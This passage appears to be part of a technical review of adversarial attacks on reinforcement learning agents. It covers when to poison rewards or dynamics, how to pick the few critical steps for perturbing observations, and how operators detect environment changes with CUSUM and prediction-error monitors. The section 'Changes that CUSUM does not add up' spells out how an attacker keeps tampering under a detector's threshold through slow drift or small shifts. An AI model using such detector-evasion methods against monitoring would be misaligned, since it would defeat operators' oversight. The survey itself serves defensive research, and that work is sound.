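Attackers can benefit from timing without access to the victim's internals. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. One of their attacks picks an arbitrary action for each state and lowers the reward whenever the agent takes it. Another lowers the reward whenever the agent takes any action except the chosen one. Both attacks become inactive once the agent stops taking the penalized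 actions. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the agent rarely took those actions after the first few rounds of training, so most of the tampering happened early.

In most tests, these attacks did more damage than an attack that changed rewards at random times under the same limits on the size and number of changes. But this is weak evidence about timing, because the random attack also ignored what the agent was doing. If an attacker deducts 5 points on a random fifth of the robot's trips, the bridge and the detour each lose 1 point on average, so the bridge remains the better route.

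The study's measure of success also favours early attacks, because it scored each attack by the best policy the agent had at any point in training. If an agent learns a good policy and an attacker ruins it later, the study still scores the attack by the good policy. An operator who deploys the final policy would see the damage that this measure leaves out.

### Pacing changes to the dynamics

In *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks* (Bector, Aradhya and colleagues, 2024), the attacker changed the environment itself. The victim learned to cross a grid of 16 cells with uneven terrain, as in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*. The attacker could raise or lower the cells up to 15 times, and the victim trained for 80 episodes between changes. The attacker's goal was to make the victim take a path three times as long as the shortest one. Earlier attacks had easier goals, mostly steering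 the victim towards an alternative that was about as good.

The attacker was also a reinforcement learning agent, with a discount factor that determined how far ahead it planned. Bector and colleagues let this factor vary during the attack. It fell when the victim's behaviour was close to the target and the terrain had changed little, so the attacker concentrated on the next few changes. It rose when the terrain had changed a lot and the victim still wasn't following the path, so the attacker looked further ahead. The reasoning is that an attacker cannot reliably predict how a victim will learn far ahead, so it should plan that far only if it finds nothing better in the near term.

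In the most successful version, the discount factor γ ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. Roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so the attacker looked about 5 changes ahead at the lower end and 100 at the upper end. The whole attack lasted at most 15 changes, so the attacker considered between about a third of the attack and all of it.

The researchers tested this version in 20 attacks and compared it with five alternatives, including a fixed discount factor of 0.90 and the earlier method from *Transferable Environment Poisoning*. Accuracy was again the share of target states where the victim preferred the attacker's action, and effort was the average change in the height of the cells. In all 20 attacks, the new version had higher average accuracy and lower average effort than each alternative. If the new version were only as good as a given alternative, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance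 of being more accurate in all 20 attacks.

The comparison with the earlier method is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers trained that method only once, as it took a long time to run, and trained the others four times each. The best way to adjust the horizon is also uncertain. In an earlier workshop paper, *Should Importance of an Attack's Future be Determined by its Current Success?*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) preferred a version that responded only to how much the terrain changed, because it needed less effort. But in the 2024 tests, that version was only about 50% accurate by the end of the attack, compared with about 65% for the fixed factor.

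These results show that an attacker gains from adjusting the pace of its changes to the victim's progress, but not which stage of training is most vulnerable. Every attack began near the start of the victim's training, and the researchers did not continue that training on restored terrain afterwards. The version that reached 50% had stopped making changes by the end, but its earlier changes to the terrain remained.

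### No direct comparison for environment dynamics

No published experiment appears to have made the same change to an environment's dynamics early in some training runs and late in others, then restored the environment and measured the remaining damage. The case for guarding the end of training most closely therefore rests mainly on reasoning like that in the bridge example, while the primacy bias is a reason not to neglect the beginning.

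Research on image classifiers offers a partial analogy. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the updates devices send to the server in federated learning shrink as training progresses, because the model already fits the examples it has seen. A reinforcement learning agent's updates may shrink for the same reason, but a tampered experience can still produce a large update because it contradicts what the agent has learned. A more important difference is that a classifier receives the same images whatever it predicts, while a robot that has switched to the detour stops collecting data about the bridge.

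An operator with a trustworthy simulator could run the missing experiment on their own agent. They would apply the same change for the same number of steps at the beginning, middle or end of training, restore the environment afterward, and compare the final policies with those from clean runs. They would need to repeat each run with several random seeds, because training results vary even without an attack. Some runs should introduce the change after exploration has fallen but before the learning rate has fallen, since the bridge example suggests that an attacker can then do lasting damage with the fewest tampered steps. Agents that lose plasticity need separate runs with the change applied late in training, because they may fail to relearn even after the environment returns to normal.

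## Finding the moments in an episode at which an attack costs most

An attacker who can reach a policy only after its training has ended must do harm within an episode. The timing matters, because a disturbance that ruins the episode at one step may have no effect at another.

In the Atari game Pong, an agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent has time to correct a wrong move while the ball is far away, but one wrong move can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* with two attacks, each on a single image. A small change to the image at step 84, when the ball was close, made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball. A change at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the agent's reward.

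These were observation attacks, and so are most of the attacks in research on timing.

### Choosing a few steps out of many

Suppose an attacker may interfere at no more than Γ of the L steps in an episode. Let b_t be 1 if the attacker interferes at step t and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses b_1 to b_L, and a perturbation for each step where b_t = 1, to minimize the agent's expected total reward subject to b_1 + … + b_L ≤ Γ.

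Without a limit on the number of attacked steps, there are 2^L ways to choose them in an episode of L steps. Even with a limit of five, an episode of 1,250 steps allows about 25 trillion choices, which is far too many to try, and the attacker must still decide what to do at each chosen step. Rating each step separately and taking the best five doesn't work either, because a successful attack changes what happens afterward. If the agent misses the ball at step 84, the rally ends, and a dangerous moment that would have come at step 130 may never occur.

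In a small environment, the attacker can avoid this search by treating the problem as an MDP whose state includes the number of attacks left. With 100 states and a budget of five attacks, there are only 600 combinations to evaluate. But an Atari agent's input is a stack of images, and there are too many possible stacks to list. Researchers therefore use a score that estimates how much the current step matters, and attack whenever the score passes a threshold.

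### The preference gap

Lin and colleagues' score is the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = highest π(a | s) − lowest π(a | s).

Suppose a Pong agent can move up, move down or stay still. When the ball is close, it chooses these with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the score is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. When the ball is far away, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and the score is only 0.05. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would act in the first situation and wait in the second, on the reasoning that a well-trained agent has a strong preference only where the other actions would reduce its reward. To attack, the attacker alters the image so that the agent picks the action that was originally least probable.

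Some agents produce Q-values instead of probabilities. Lin and colleagues convert these to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each Q-value and divides each result by the sum of the results. For the robot at the river, Q-values of 9 for the bridge and 6 for the detour give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of 0.91.

They tested the rule on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command, using agents trained with deep Q-learning or A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. For comparison, they also attacked every step, as in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). On average, the timed attack reduced reward as much as the every-step attack while altering only 25% of the observations. The timed attack was white-box because the attacker needed the agent's network to calculate both the score and the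 perturbations.

The 25% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It is an average over particular games and agents, and later attacks needed far fewer steps.

### Value, predicted damage and learned timing

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong agent only when its own estimate of the state's value was above 1.4, reasoning that it was then close to winning a point. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, did much less harm. Both attacks used the same method to alter images and altered nearly the same number of frames, so this is fairly direct evidence that timing matters.

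However, the next action can be unimportant even when the value is high. Once the robot has crossed the bridge and only has to walk up the far bank, its expected reward is at its highest, but a stumble there would barely reduce it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried to predict the damage. Their attacker trains a model of the environment and uses it to compare what happens if the agent acts normally with what happens if it takes a wrong action. In the racing simulator TORCS, the attacker tried 200 steering angles for a single step and predicted how far each would put the car from the centre of the road three steps later. If the difference from the normal path exceeded a threshold, the attacker altered the car's observation to make the agent steer at that angle. The model identified the critical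 moments correctly 81.5% of the time.

In another method, a second reinforcement learning agent, the antagonist, learned when to attack and which wrong action to cause. Its reward was the negative of the victim's. It was limited to a fixed number of attacks per episode, and the method required no measure of danger designed for the task.

The table gives the number of attacked steps that each method needed. The Atari figures are for a single life, not a whole game.

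| Task | Preference gap | Predicted damage | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not tested |

In four MuJoCo tasks, the antagonist needed to feed the agent false observations for between one step (for the one-legged Hopper) and five steps (for the two-legged Half Cheetah). Each step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so about 20 milliseconds of false observations were enough in all four tasks.

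Attacking at so few steps required knowledge and preparation. The prediction model learned from about 20 million frames taken from the victim's own training, and for the Atari games it predicted the contents of the game's memory instead of the screen. Someone who can only watch the agent play would have neither the training frames nor the memory contents. The antagonists for the MuJoCo tasks trained for 8 million frames.

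*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) also trained an attacker to choose when to act, rewarding it both for reducing the victim's score and for acting rarely. In one Pong example, this attacker altered 4% of the observations and reduced the victim's score to −11.44, while another attack altered 56% and reduced it only to −9.38. The learned attack was specific to the game, though. On a combined measure of damage and stealth with a maximum of 1, an attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 there and 0.04 on Pong.

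### An advantage-based attack at every step

An attacker can also use a score to decide what to do at each step instead of when to act. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack that perturbs every observation. It indicates how much more damage an attacker can do by acting at every step than by acting only at chosen moments.

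The advantage of a perturbation is how much more harm it is expected to do than a baseline for the same situation. He et al. estimate it from recorded attacks, then shrink large values by replacing each advantage A with A / (1 + λ|A|), where λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9, while an advantage of 0.1 becomes about 0.09. This stops a few large overestimates from dominating the attack. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then generates each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and earlier perturbations. It uses windows of the last 5, 10 and 20 steps so that it can coordinate successive perturbations.

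The table shows the average score of a deep Q-learning agent in Breakout. The fast gradient sign method is a simple attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most weakens the agent's preferred action. When the attacker did not know the agent's policy, they prepared the attack on substitute agents.

| Attack | Score, policy known | Score, policy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 355.83 | 355.83 |
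| Preference gap | 57.68 | 68.32 |
| Fast gradient sign method, every step | 34.30 | 118.32 |
| Advantage-based, every step | 6.56 | 28.32 |

When the attacker knows the policy, the fall from 34.30 to 6.56 is due to better perturbations, since both attacks act at every step. The difference between 57.68 and 6.56 also reflects how often each attack acts, so it doesn't show that attacks timed by the preference gap come at the wrong moments.

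The difference was larger for agents that had trained on adversarial examples. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one such agent scored 17.88 without an attack, 15.12 under the preference-gap attack and −10.21 under the advantage-based one. An agent that resists a timed attack may therefore still fail badly against a stronger attack.

Acting at every step makes an attack easier to notice. In Pong, one detector caught 45% of the frames altered by the advantage-based attack and 69% of those altered by the preference-gap attack. If the detector's misses were independent, the advantage-based attack would alter ten frames undetected only about 0.3% of the time. An attack that altered two frames would go undetected about 10% of the time, even at the 69% detection rate.

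### Why confidence is an imperfect sign of importance

The preference gap measures how sure the agent is of its action, not how much reward a mistake would lose. In TORCS, Sun and colleagues found that Lin and colleagues' rule tended to attack on a straight stretch of road. The agent earned a lot of reward there and strongly preferred to keep going straight, but the car had room to recover from a steering error. Predicted damage was highest near a corner, where the car was less stable. This explains much of the difference between 80 steps and one.

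The gap also depends on details unrelated to danger, such as how many actions have the same effect. Kos and Song point out that Pong has six actions but only three different effects. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to moving up, split equally between two "up" buttons, and 0.025 to each of the other four buttons. Its preference gap is 0.45 − 0.025 = 0.425, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would wait. If the attacker grouped the buttons by effect, the gap would be 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

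For agents with Q-values, the scale of the rewards matters too. If two actions differ by 0.1 in Q-value, the softmax gives a gap of 0.05 between their probabilities. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the difference in Q-value to 1 and the gap to 0.46, although the best policy stays the same. A threshold on the gap that works for one agent may therefore be useless for another.

Li and colleagues note that some attackers do the opposite and act only when the Q-values are close together, to avoid detection. An agent can therefore be attacked even when its preference gap is low.

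### Timing changes to the environment itself

*Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification* (Yu, Wang and Zhang, 2021) applied the idea to environment parameters, such as the length of a pole or the mass of a robot's torso. The attacker acted during training so that agents would learn to cope with such changes. Each agent drew its actions at random around a preferred value, and a small standard deviation meant that it was sure of its action. The attacker changed a parameter when the standard deviation fell below a threshold, which was 0.2 for two simple balancing tasks and 0.9 for two walking or hopping robots. Because an agent is unsure of its actions early in training, this rule also gives it time to learn the basics before the attacks begin.

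To pick the new value, the attacker sampled 20 candidates between 0.67 and 1.5 times the normal value. It preferred values that would greatly change the agent's next observation. A second term favoured values far from the one used before the last change, because without it the attacker tended to switch back and forth between two extremes.

In Yu and colleagues' setup, more than 40 steps had to pass between parameter changes, which allows about 24 changes in 1,000 steps. Their main agent had to work out the current parameters from its last ten steps, which it could not have done if the parameters had kept changing. The interval limits how often a parameter can change, but not the size of each change.

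Agents trained against this attacker coped better with altered parameters than agents trained with random changes at regular intervals. But the random changes differed from the attacker's in size as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't show that the moments were well chosen. Timing probably also matters less here than in attacks that falsify images, because a false image is gone at the next step, while a heavier torso stays heavy until the next change. Unless the attacker soon reverses it, the change will affect critical and harmless moments alike.

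The preference gap can be the wrong score for a brief change to the dynamics. If the robot is halfway across the bridge and can lead equally safely with either foot, its preference gap is zero, and making it switch feet would do no harm. But if a plank breaks at that moment, the robot gets −10 instead of 10. The expected loss from a one-step change to the dynamics is the probability that it diverts the robot, multiplied by the discounted difference in value between the two next states. An attacker who can alter the environment should therefore look for moments when a very bad state is within reach, regardless of the preference gap.

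### When there is nothing to wait for

Some tasks have no short critical moment. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who jams the link between a controller and its machine. During a jam, the motors keep following the last command they received. Like other attacks on actions, this changes the effective dynamics.

The attacker learned by trial and error when to jam. Against a conventional controller that balanced a pendulum or a pole on a cart, it began at the first step of every episode and jammed without a break. It gained nothing by waiting or pausing, because the controller used every clear step to reduce the error that grew during jamming.

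Waiting did help the attacker against some learned controllers, which sent commands less often and set the timing of their own commands. Against one such controller, the attacker in a sample episode let the pole drift for about 0.24 seconds before jamming the link. On average, it needed 0.40 seconds of jamming to make the pole fall, compared with 0.91 seconds for an attacker that jammed as soon as jamming would push the pole further from balance.

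Haroon and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of jammed steps an attack needs on each machine. For the pendulum, a standard measure of its distance from balance can grow by a factor of at most 1.22², or about 1.49, per jammed step. The measure must grow about 27-fold from a typical start before the pendulum is lost. Eight steps allow at most a 24-fold increase, so the attacker needs at least nine, or 0.45 seconds. In the simulation, a continuous jam had to last 30 steps to make the pendulum fall in 95% of episodes. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the pendulum's motion, but an engineer can do it before running any tests.

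### Choosing which moments to test and protect

A defender can use the same scores to find the moments when an agent is vulnerable, although these studies used them only to attack or train agents. Defenders can predict damage much more easily than most attackers can, because they have full access to the policy and a trustworthy simulator.

The preference gap is cheap to calculate for every step of a recorded episode, so it is a reasonable first filter. At the steps with the highest scores, the defender can then measure the cost directly:

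1. Reset the simulator to the recorded step.
2. Force a wrong action, or change the dynamics for a few steps.
3. Let the policy carry on as normal.
4. Compare the total reward with that of an undisturbed run from the same step.

For a car with seven steering positions and an episode of 400 steps, trying every position at every step 20 times would take 56,000 runs. Testing only 40 steps would take 5,600. Some of the 40 should be picked at random from steps with a small preference gap, because ranking steps by that gap would probably miss corners and breaking planks. If attacks at those steps greatly reduce the return, the defender needs a different way to choose which steps to test. Wrong actions and changed dynamics also need separate rankings, since the robot halfway across the bridge is safe from a wrong action but not from a breaking plank.

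Evenly spaced disturbances are a weaker test than well-timed ones. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned world model, alters every n-th observation to find the lowest frequency that destabilizes the agent. This is useful for comparing agents, but Kos and Song's Pong agent coped far better with disturbances to 125 evenly spaced frames than to 120 chosen ones. An agent's tolerance for regular disturbances is therefore a poor guide to how many well-timed ones it can survive.

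The type of perturbation matters as well as its timing. Li and colleagues trained the victim agents further against the attacker that had learned when to attack. In a boxing game, the retrained agent scored 74.66 without an attack, 58.56 under the type of perturbation it had trained against, and 36.34 under another type.

Once the operator knows when an attack does the most damage, they can concentrate protection there, for example by having the car slow down before corners and compare two sensors. The protection has to start early enough. Lin and colleagues' second attack, the enchanting attack, used a series of false images to lead an agent to a state the attacker had chosen. In three of the five games, it succeeded more than 70% of the time when the state was less than 40 steps away. An attacker could use such a series to put a car in the wrong lane well before the corner, so a second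 sensor that switches on only at the corner would be too late. For a jammed link, the minimum number of steps sets the deadline, so a backup link for the pendulum should take over before nine steps have been lost.

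## Detecting a changed environment from the agent's own data

An operator who knows the dangerous moments in an episode still has to notice when the environment starts to change. The easiest evidence to collect is the agent's own record of states, actions and rewards. A detector turns this record into a number that should rise after a change, and it raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold.

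### Choosing a signal

| Signal | What the detector compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Recent rewards with earlier ones | Changes that have cost the agent little so far |
| Prediction error | The next state with a learned model's forecast | Changes where the model was already inaccurate, or that it has had time to learn |
| Value inconsistency | A state's estimated value with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state | Changes that lead to different states of equal value |
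| Trajectories | Recent sequences of states with earlier ones | Changes smaller than the normal variation between episodes |

Reward is the easiest signal to collect, but it can stay almost constant while the environment changes. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) added noise to a task in which a cart balances a pole, at a level that lowered the agent's total reward by only 1%. Their detector ignores rewards. For each coordinate of the state, it calculates the average over the last ten steps and the similarity between the latest value and the others.

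The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment after the change than to a random normal moment. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored 0.90 when noise that changed over time in a simple pattern affected only the agent's observations, and 0.77 when such noise affected the environment's dynamics.

All four signals depend on what the agent does. If the robot always takes the detour, its log is the same whether the bridge is sound or broken. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that no passive monitor can detect a change that leaves the deployed policy's trajectories the same, so the operator has to intervene to find it.

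### False alarms and delay

A detector can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed or by raising it too late. The detection delay is the time between the change point and the alarm. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) defines the false-alarm rate as 1 divided by the expected time until an alarm in an environment that never changes. A rate of 0.001 means an average of 1,000 steps before a false alarm.

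The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, shows how the two are related. For each new observation, it takes the logarithm of

probability of the observation after the change / probability before the change

and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the test resets it to zero. Otherwise, a long normal period would build up a large negative sum that later evidence would first have to cancel. The alarm comes when the sum exceeds a threshold.

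Suppose the operator wants to detect a drop in the probability of crossing the bridge safely from 0.95 to 0.7. A fall is six times as likely on the weak bridge, so each fall adds ln 6, or about 1.79, to the running total. A safe crossing is less likely on the weak bridge, so each one subtracts about 0.31. With a threshold of 6.9, four falls in a row trigger an alarm, while safe crossings soon cancel out an occasional fall.

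Alegre and colleagues cite two results that turn this into a rule for choosing the threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the operator can set the threshold to |ln α|. When α is small, the worst-case expected delay is then about

|ln α| / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. D is also the average amount that each observation adds to the sum after the change. The table applies the formula to the bridge, where p was 0.95 before the change.

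| New value of p | D per crossing | Delay, one false alarm per 1,000 crossings | Delay, one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.070 | 98 crossings | 197 crossings |
| 0.7 | 0.324 | 21 crossings | 43 crossings |
| 0.5 | 0.830 | 8 crossings | 17 crossings |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the detection delay, so a strict threshold is often worthwhile. The size of the change, measured as a divergence, affects the delay more. The attacker in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* keeps this divergence small, which should also make the attack slower to detect.

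These delays are optimistic because the test assumes that the operator knows the new probability in advance. Alegre and colleagues had their agent learn a separate model for each set of conditions it encountered. Their detector keeps a sum for each known model and another for conditions that no known model fits. They set the threshold at 100, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³. In a simulated two-legged running robot, the sums still crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change, because a disabled joint makes the robot's movements extremely unlikely under the old model.

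### When a short delay means nothing

A detector that raises alarms at random will soon appear to detect any change. A detector's delay in detecting a change is therefore informative only if it is much shorter than the usual time between that detector's false alarms.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tested reward monitoring with two agents that had to cooperate. One saw the colour of a target and sent a message, and the other used the message to find the target. After 20,000 of 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed which target earned the reward. They compared three detectors that used only each episode's total reward, with three training runs for each.

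All three detectors checked whether the latest ten values had a different distribution from earlier values. The first used the raw rewards, and the second used their average over the last eight episodes. The third, called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), measured how sharply that average was changing.

| Signal | Average delay | Average number of alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 18,424 episodes in one run, no detection in two | 0 |
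| Smoothed rewards | 104 episodes | 298 |
| PPR | 251 episodes | 11 |

Smoothed rewards triggered 298 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67 episodes. At that rate, an alarm within about 100 episodes of the change would be likely even if the change had no effect on the detector, so smoothed rewards may only seem to give the fastest detection. PPR raised a false alarm only about once every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is better evidence that it responded to the change.

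However, PPR was sensitive to its settings. In a second experiment, the colours of the targets changed instead. Giving less weight to the latest movement in the average cut PPR's delay from 262 to 142 episodes but raised the number of early alarms from 8 to 44. With all the weight on the latest movement, PPR missed the change in all three runs. An operator would need to tune these settings on runs with known changes, and three runs per setting are too few to do that reliably.

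### CUSUM on a world model's prediction error

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applied CUSUM to an agent called DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The agent already calculates how far its model's predictions are from what it then observes, so the detector needs no additional network. It works as follows:

1. Every 100 frames, it reads the prediction error and smooths it lightly.
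2. It subtracts the average of 100 earlier readings, leaving out the most recent ones, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the standardised error.
3. It subtracts a slack of 0.5 from the standardised error and adds the rest to the running sum, which cannot fall below zero.
4. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 8.

The detector cannot raise an alarm during its first 60 readings. While the environment is normal, the standardised error is close to zero, so the slack makes the sum shrink on average.

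If the environment changes and the standardised error jumps to 2.5, each reading adds 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 to the sum. Starting from 0, the sum equals the threshold of 8 at the fourth reading and exceeds it at the fifth, so the alarm comes after 500 frames.

Yang tested the detector on a two-legged walker in a simulation where gravity suddenly doubled. In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames (about two to ten readings) after the change, and never before it. By the same arithmetic, the standardised error must average above 4.5 to trigger an alarm at the second reading, but only a little more than 1.3 to trigger one at the tenth.

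In an idealised case, the threshold of 8 can be converted into a false-alarm rate. If the standardised errors were independent and normally distributed, subtracting 0.5 would give exactly the log ratio for a jump of one standard deviation. The rule |ln α| = 8 would then give at most one false alarm in about 3,000 readings, or 300,000 frames. Real readings do not meet these conditions, partly because smoothing makes neighbouring readings similar. Yang did not calibrate the detector to a target rate and suggests doing so as future work.

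The absence of early alarms is encouraging, but the test was short. In the main experiment, each run had 40,000 frames before the change. If the detector tests followed the same schedule, the three runs gave the detector about 100,000 frames in which to raise a false alarm. A detector that averages one false alarm per 100,000 frames would have more than a one-in-three chance of raising none in such a test. The runs also started from the same trained agent, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on another one. Yang also halved the strength of the walker's motors in other experiments, but reports the detector's delays only for changes in gravity.

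### Changes that CUSUM does not add up

An attacker who knows the rule could keep the standardised error below the slack of 0.5. If the error is 0.4, each reading contributes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the sum stays at zero however long the tampering lasts.

A second weakness is that a moving baseline also adjusts to slow tampering, which can then go undetected. Yang chose a moving baseline because the prediction error also changes while the agent is learning, and with a fixed baseline, ordinary learning would look like a change in the environment.

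Suppose an attacker makes the error grow by 0.005 of its original standard deviation at each reading. The baseline's average lags by about 55 readings, so the latest error is about 55 × 0.005 ≈ 0.27 standard deviations above it. This is below the slack, so the sum does not grow. After 1,000 readings, or 100,000 frames, the error has risen by 5 standard deviations without an alarm. A sudden jump of 2.5 standard deviations would have triggered an alarm after 500 frames.

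Small sudden changes can go undetected in the same way. If the error jumps to 0.6 and stays there, a test with a fixed baseline adds 0.1 to its sum per reading and raises an alarm after 81 readings. With the moving baseline, the sum peaks at about 1.2 after roughly 20 readings and then shrinks, because by then the baseline includes readings from the changed environment.

These conclusions are deduced from the rule and ignore random fluctuations, which can raise the sum by chance. Yang tested only abrupt changes. Still, the deductions suggest that an operator who freezes a policy could, as a precaution, also freeze the prediction model and compare its errors with a fixed baseline from a period the operator trusts. An agent that is still learning could use both tests, with a higher threshold for the fixed baseline to allow for ordinary learning.

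A detector can also fail when conditions change very fast. Alegre and colleagues give their agent a warm-up period in each new set of conditions, because it must learn what is normal before it can detect a change. They note that if there were no limit on the speed of change, an adversary could make every method fail. After its initial training, however, their agent performed well when conditions changed every 25 steps.

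### How well prediction error works

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built an early benchmark for this problem from seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and walking on four legs. For each task, they recorded 10,000 normal episodes to train prediction models. They then introduced eight kinds of change at random times. Four corrupted the agent's sensors, and four altered the dynamics by changing the wind, gravity or the agent's body. They avoided changes that made the agent crash immediately, since those are easy to detect and leave no time to respond.

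Changed dynamics were harder to detect than faulty sensors. Four types of prediction model had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. Yet the changed dynamics tended to reduce the agent's reward more. Results for observation attacks may therefore make environment attacks look easier to detect than they are.

Danesh and Fern used CUSUM to turn prediction errors into alarms. On average, the detectors raised an alarm only five to eight steps after the dynamics changed, but they also raised alarms on 10% to 18% of normal steps. If those false alarms were spread at random, one would come every six to ten steps even without a change. Danesh and Fern consider these false-alarm rates far too high for practical use.

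Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, because small errors had time to grow. It did not help detect changed dynamics, and it delayed every alarm by at least the length of the forecast.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a newer benchmark that covers more kinds of detector, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, the spaceship simulation, using one frozen policy. They trained each detector on 30 normal episodes and tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. The faults began a third of the way through an episode of up to 500 steps. The table gives the best result any detector achieved for each of six faults.

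| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics of recent states | 0.999 |
| Sudden change in dynamics | Prediction error | 0.927 |
| Engine control that sticks | Density of normal states | 0.919 |
| Dynamics that change over 200 steps | Prediction error | 0.869 |
| Delayed observations | Prediction error | 0.697 |
| Changed dynamics for one action only | Prediction error | 0.636 |

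The last fault altered the spaceship's motion only when it fired its main engine. An efficient attacker would do something similar, since environment poisoning often needs to change the effects of only a few actions. But the score counts every later step as abnormal, including those when the main engine was off and the motion was normal. A detector that summed errors separately for each action might do better.

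The prediction-error detector had the best average AUROC, 0.874. It uses several neural networks to generate possible next states and measures the distance from the closest one to the actual next state. A high AUROC does not guarantee a quick alarm, because AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold. Mittag and colleagues set this detector's threshold to its highest score on a set of normal data, a cautious rule that they did not tune for speed.

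CUSUM came last with an average of 0.495, no better than guessing. Its performance depends on the signal it adds up, so this result does not show that it fails in every use. Yang gave it a measure of how badly a model predicted the environment, as did Alegre and colleagues.

How well prediction error ranks against other signals also varies between tests. In tests by Aljaafari and colleagues, the same type of detector scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on a robot arm with noisy dynamics, while their own simpler detector scored between 0.70 and 0.87. They argue that methods based on prediction error miss patterns that extend over several steps. Operators should therefore test more than one signal on their own system before relying on any of them.

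Mittag and colleagues also found that such tests can overstate how well a detector works. One detector appeared to do well because its scores differed between early and late steps, even in normal episodes. Its average AUROC fell to 0.539 when they compared each abnormal step with the same step of a normal episode. A spaceship near the ground moves differently from one high up, so a detector needs a baseline for each stage of the task.

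### Comparing stored episodes

An operator who does not need an immediate alarm can compare whole batches of data. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* treats each episode as a string in which every state is a letter. One of its measures, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The method calculates these distances for two batches of episodes and tests statistically whether the batches' average distances differ.

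The first experiment used a maze of 25 cells, where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The researchers generated 1,000 episodes under the original probabilities and 1,000 under each of four altered versions, and compared every episode with the best route. They repeated this with a policy that chose its actions partly at random. Each of the ten measures detected from five to all eight of the changes, and none gave a false alarm in ten tests without a change. At the usual 5% significance level, a measure has about a 60% chance of giving no false alarms in ten independent tests, so this result does not show that the true rate is near zero.

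In a second experiment, with a pole on a cart, the researchers changed gravity in small steps and trained a new agent at each setting. The policy changed along with the environment, so the detected difference may come from either. Using the same fixed policy at every setting would have isolated the effect of the environment.

The distance also does not always grow with the size of the change. In one altered version of the maze, the episodes were closer to the best route on average than in the original, so an operator should look for decreases in distance as well as increases.

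*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for changes in the Q-values of the best policy. For each possible change point, the test estimates these Q-values once from the earlier data and once from the later data. It then takes the largest weighted difference between the two estimates, giving less weight to change points near either end, where one estimate rests on little data. It recalculates the result many times with random weights on the estimation errors to find how large a difference chance alone could produce. The test can detect sudden and gradual changes.

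Li and colleagues tested for changes in the environment using data from a 2018 study that sent medical interns messages encouraging them to move more. Such messages can lose their effect as people get used to them. In some medical specialties, allowing for such changes led to policies with an estimated gain of about 100 steps per person per day.

Testing Q-values filters out changes that don't affect future rewards, but it can still flag changes that don't require a new policy. For example, a drop in the bridge's crossing probability from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the Q-value of crossing, but crossing is still the best choice. Detectors that monitor the dynamics can also filter out harmless changes that are small enough. In one of Alegre and colleagues' tests, a headwind did not set off the detector because it hardly affected the runner's movements, and the existing policy still worked well.

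### Why an alarm does not identify an attacker

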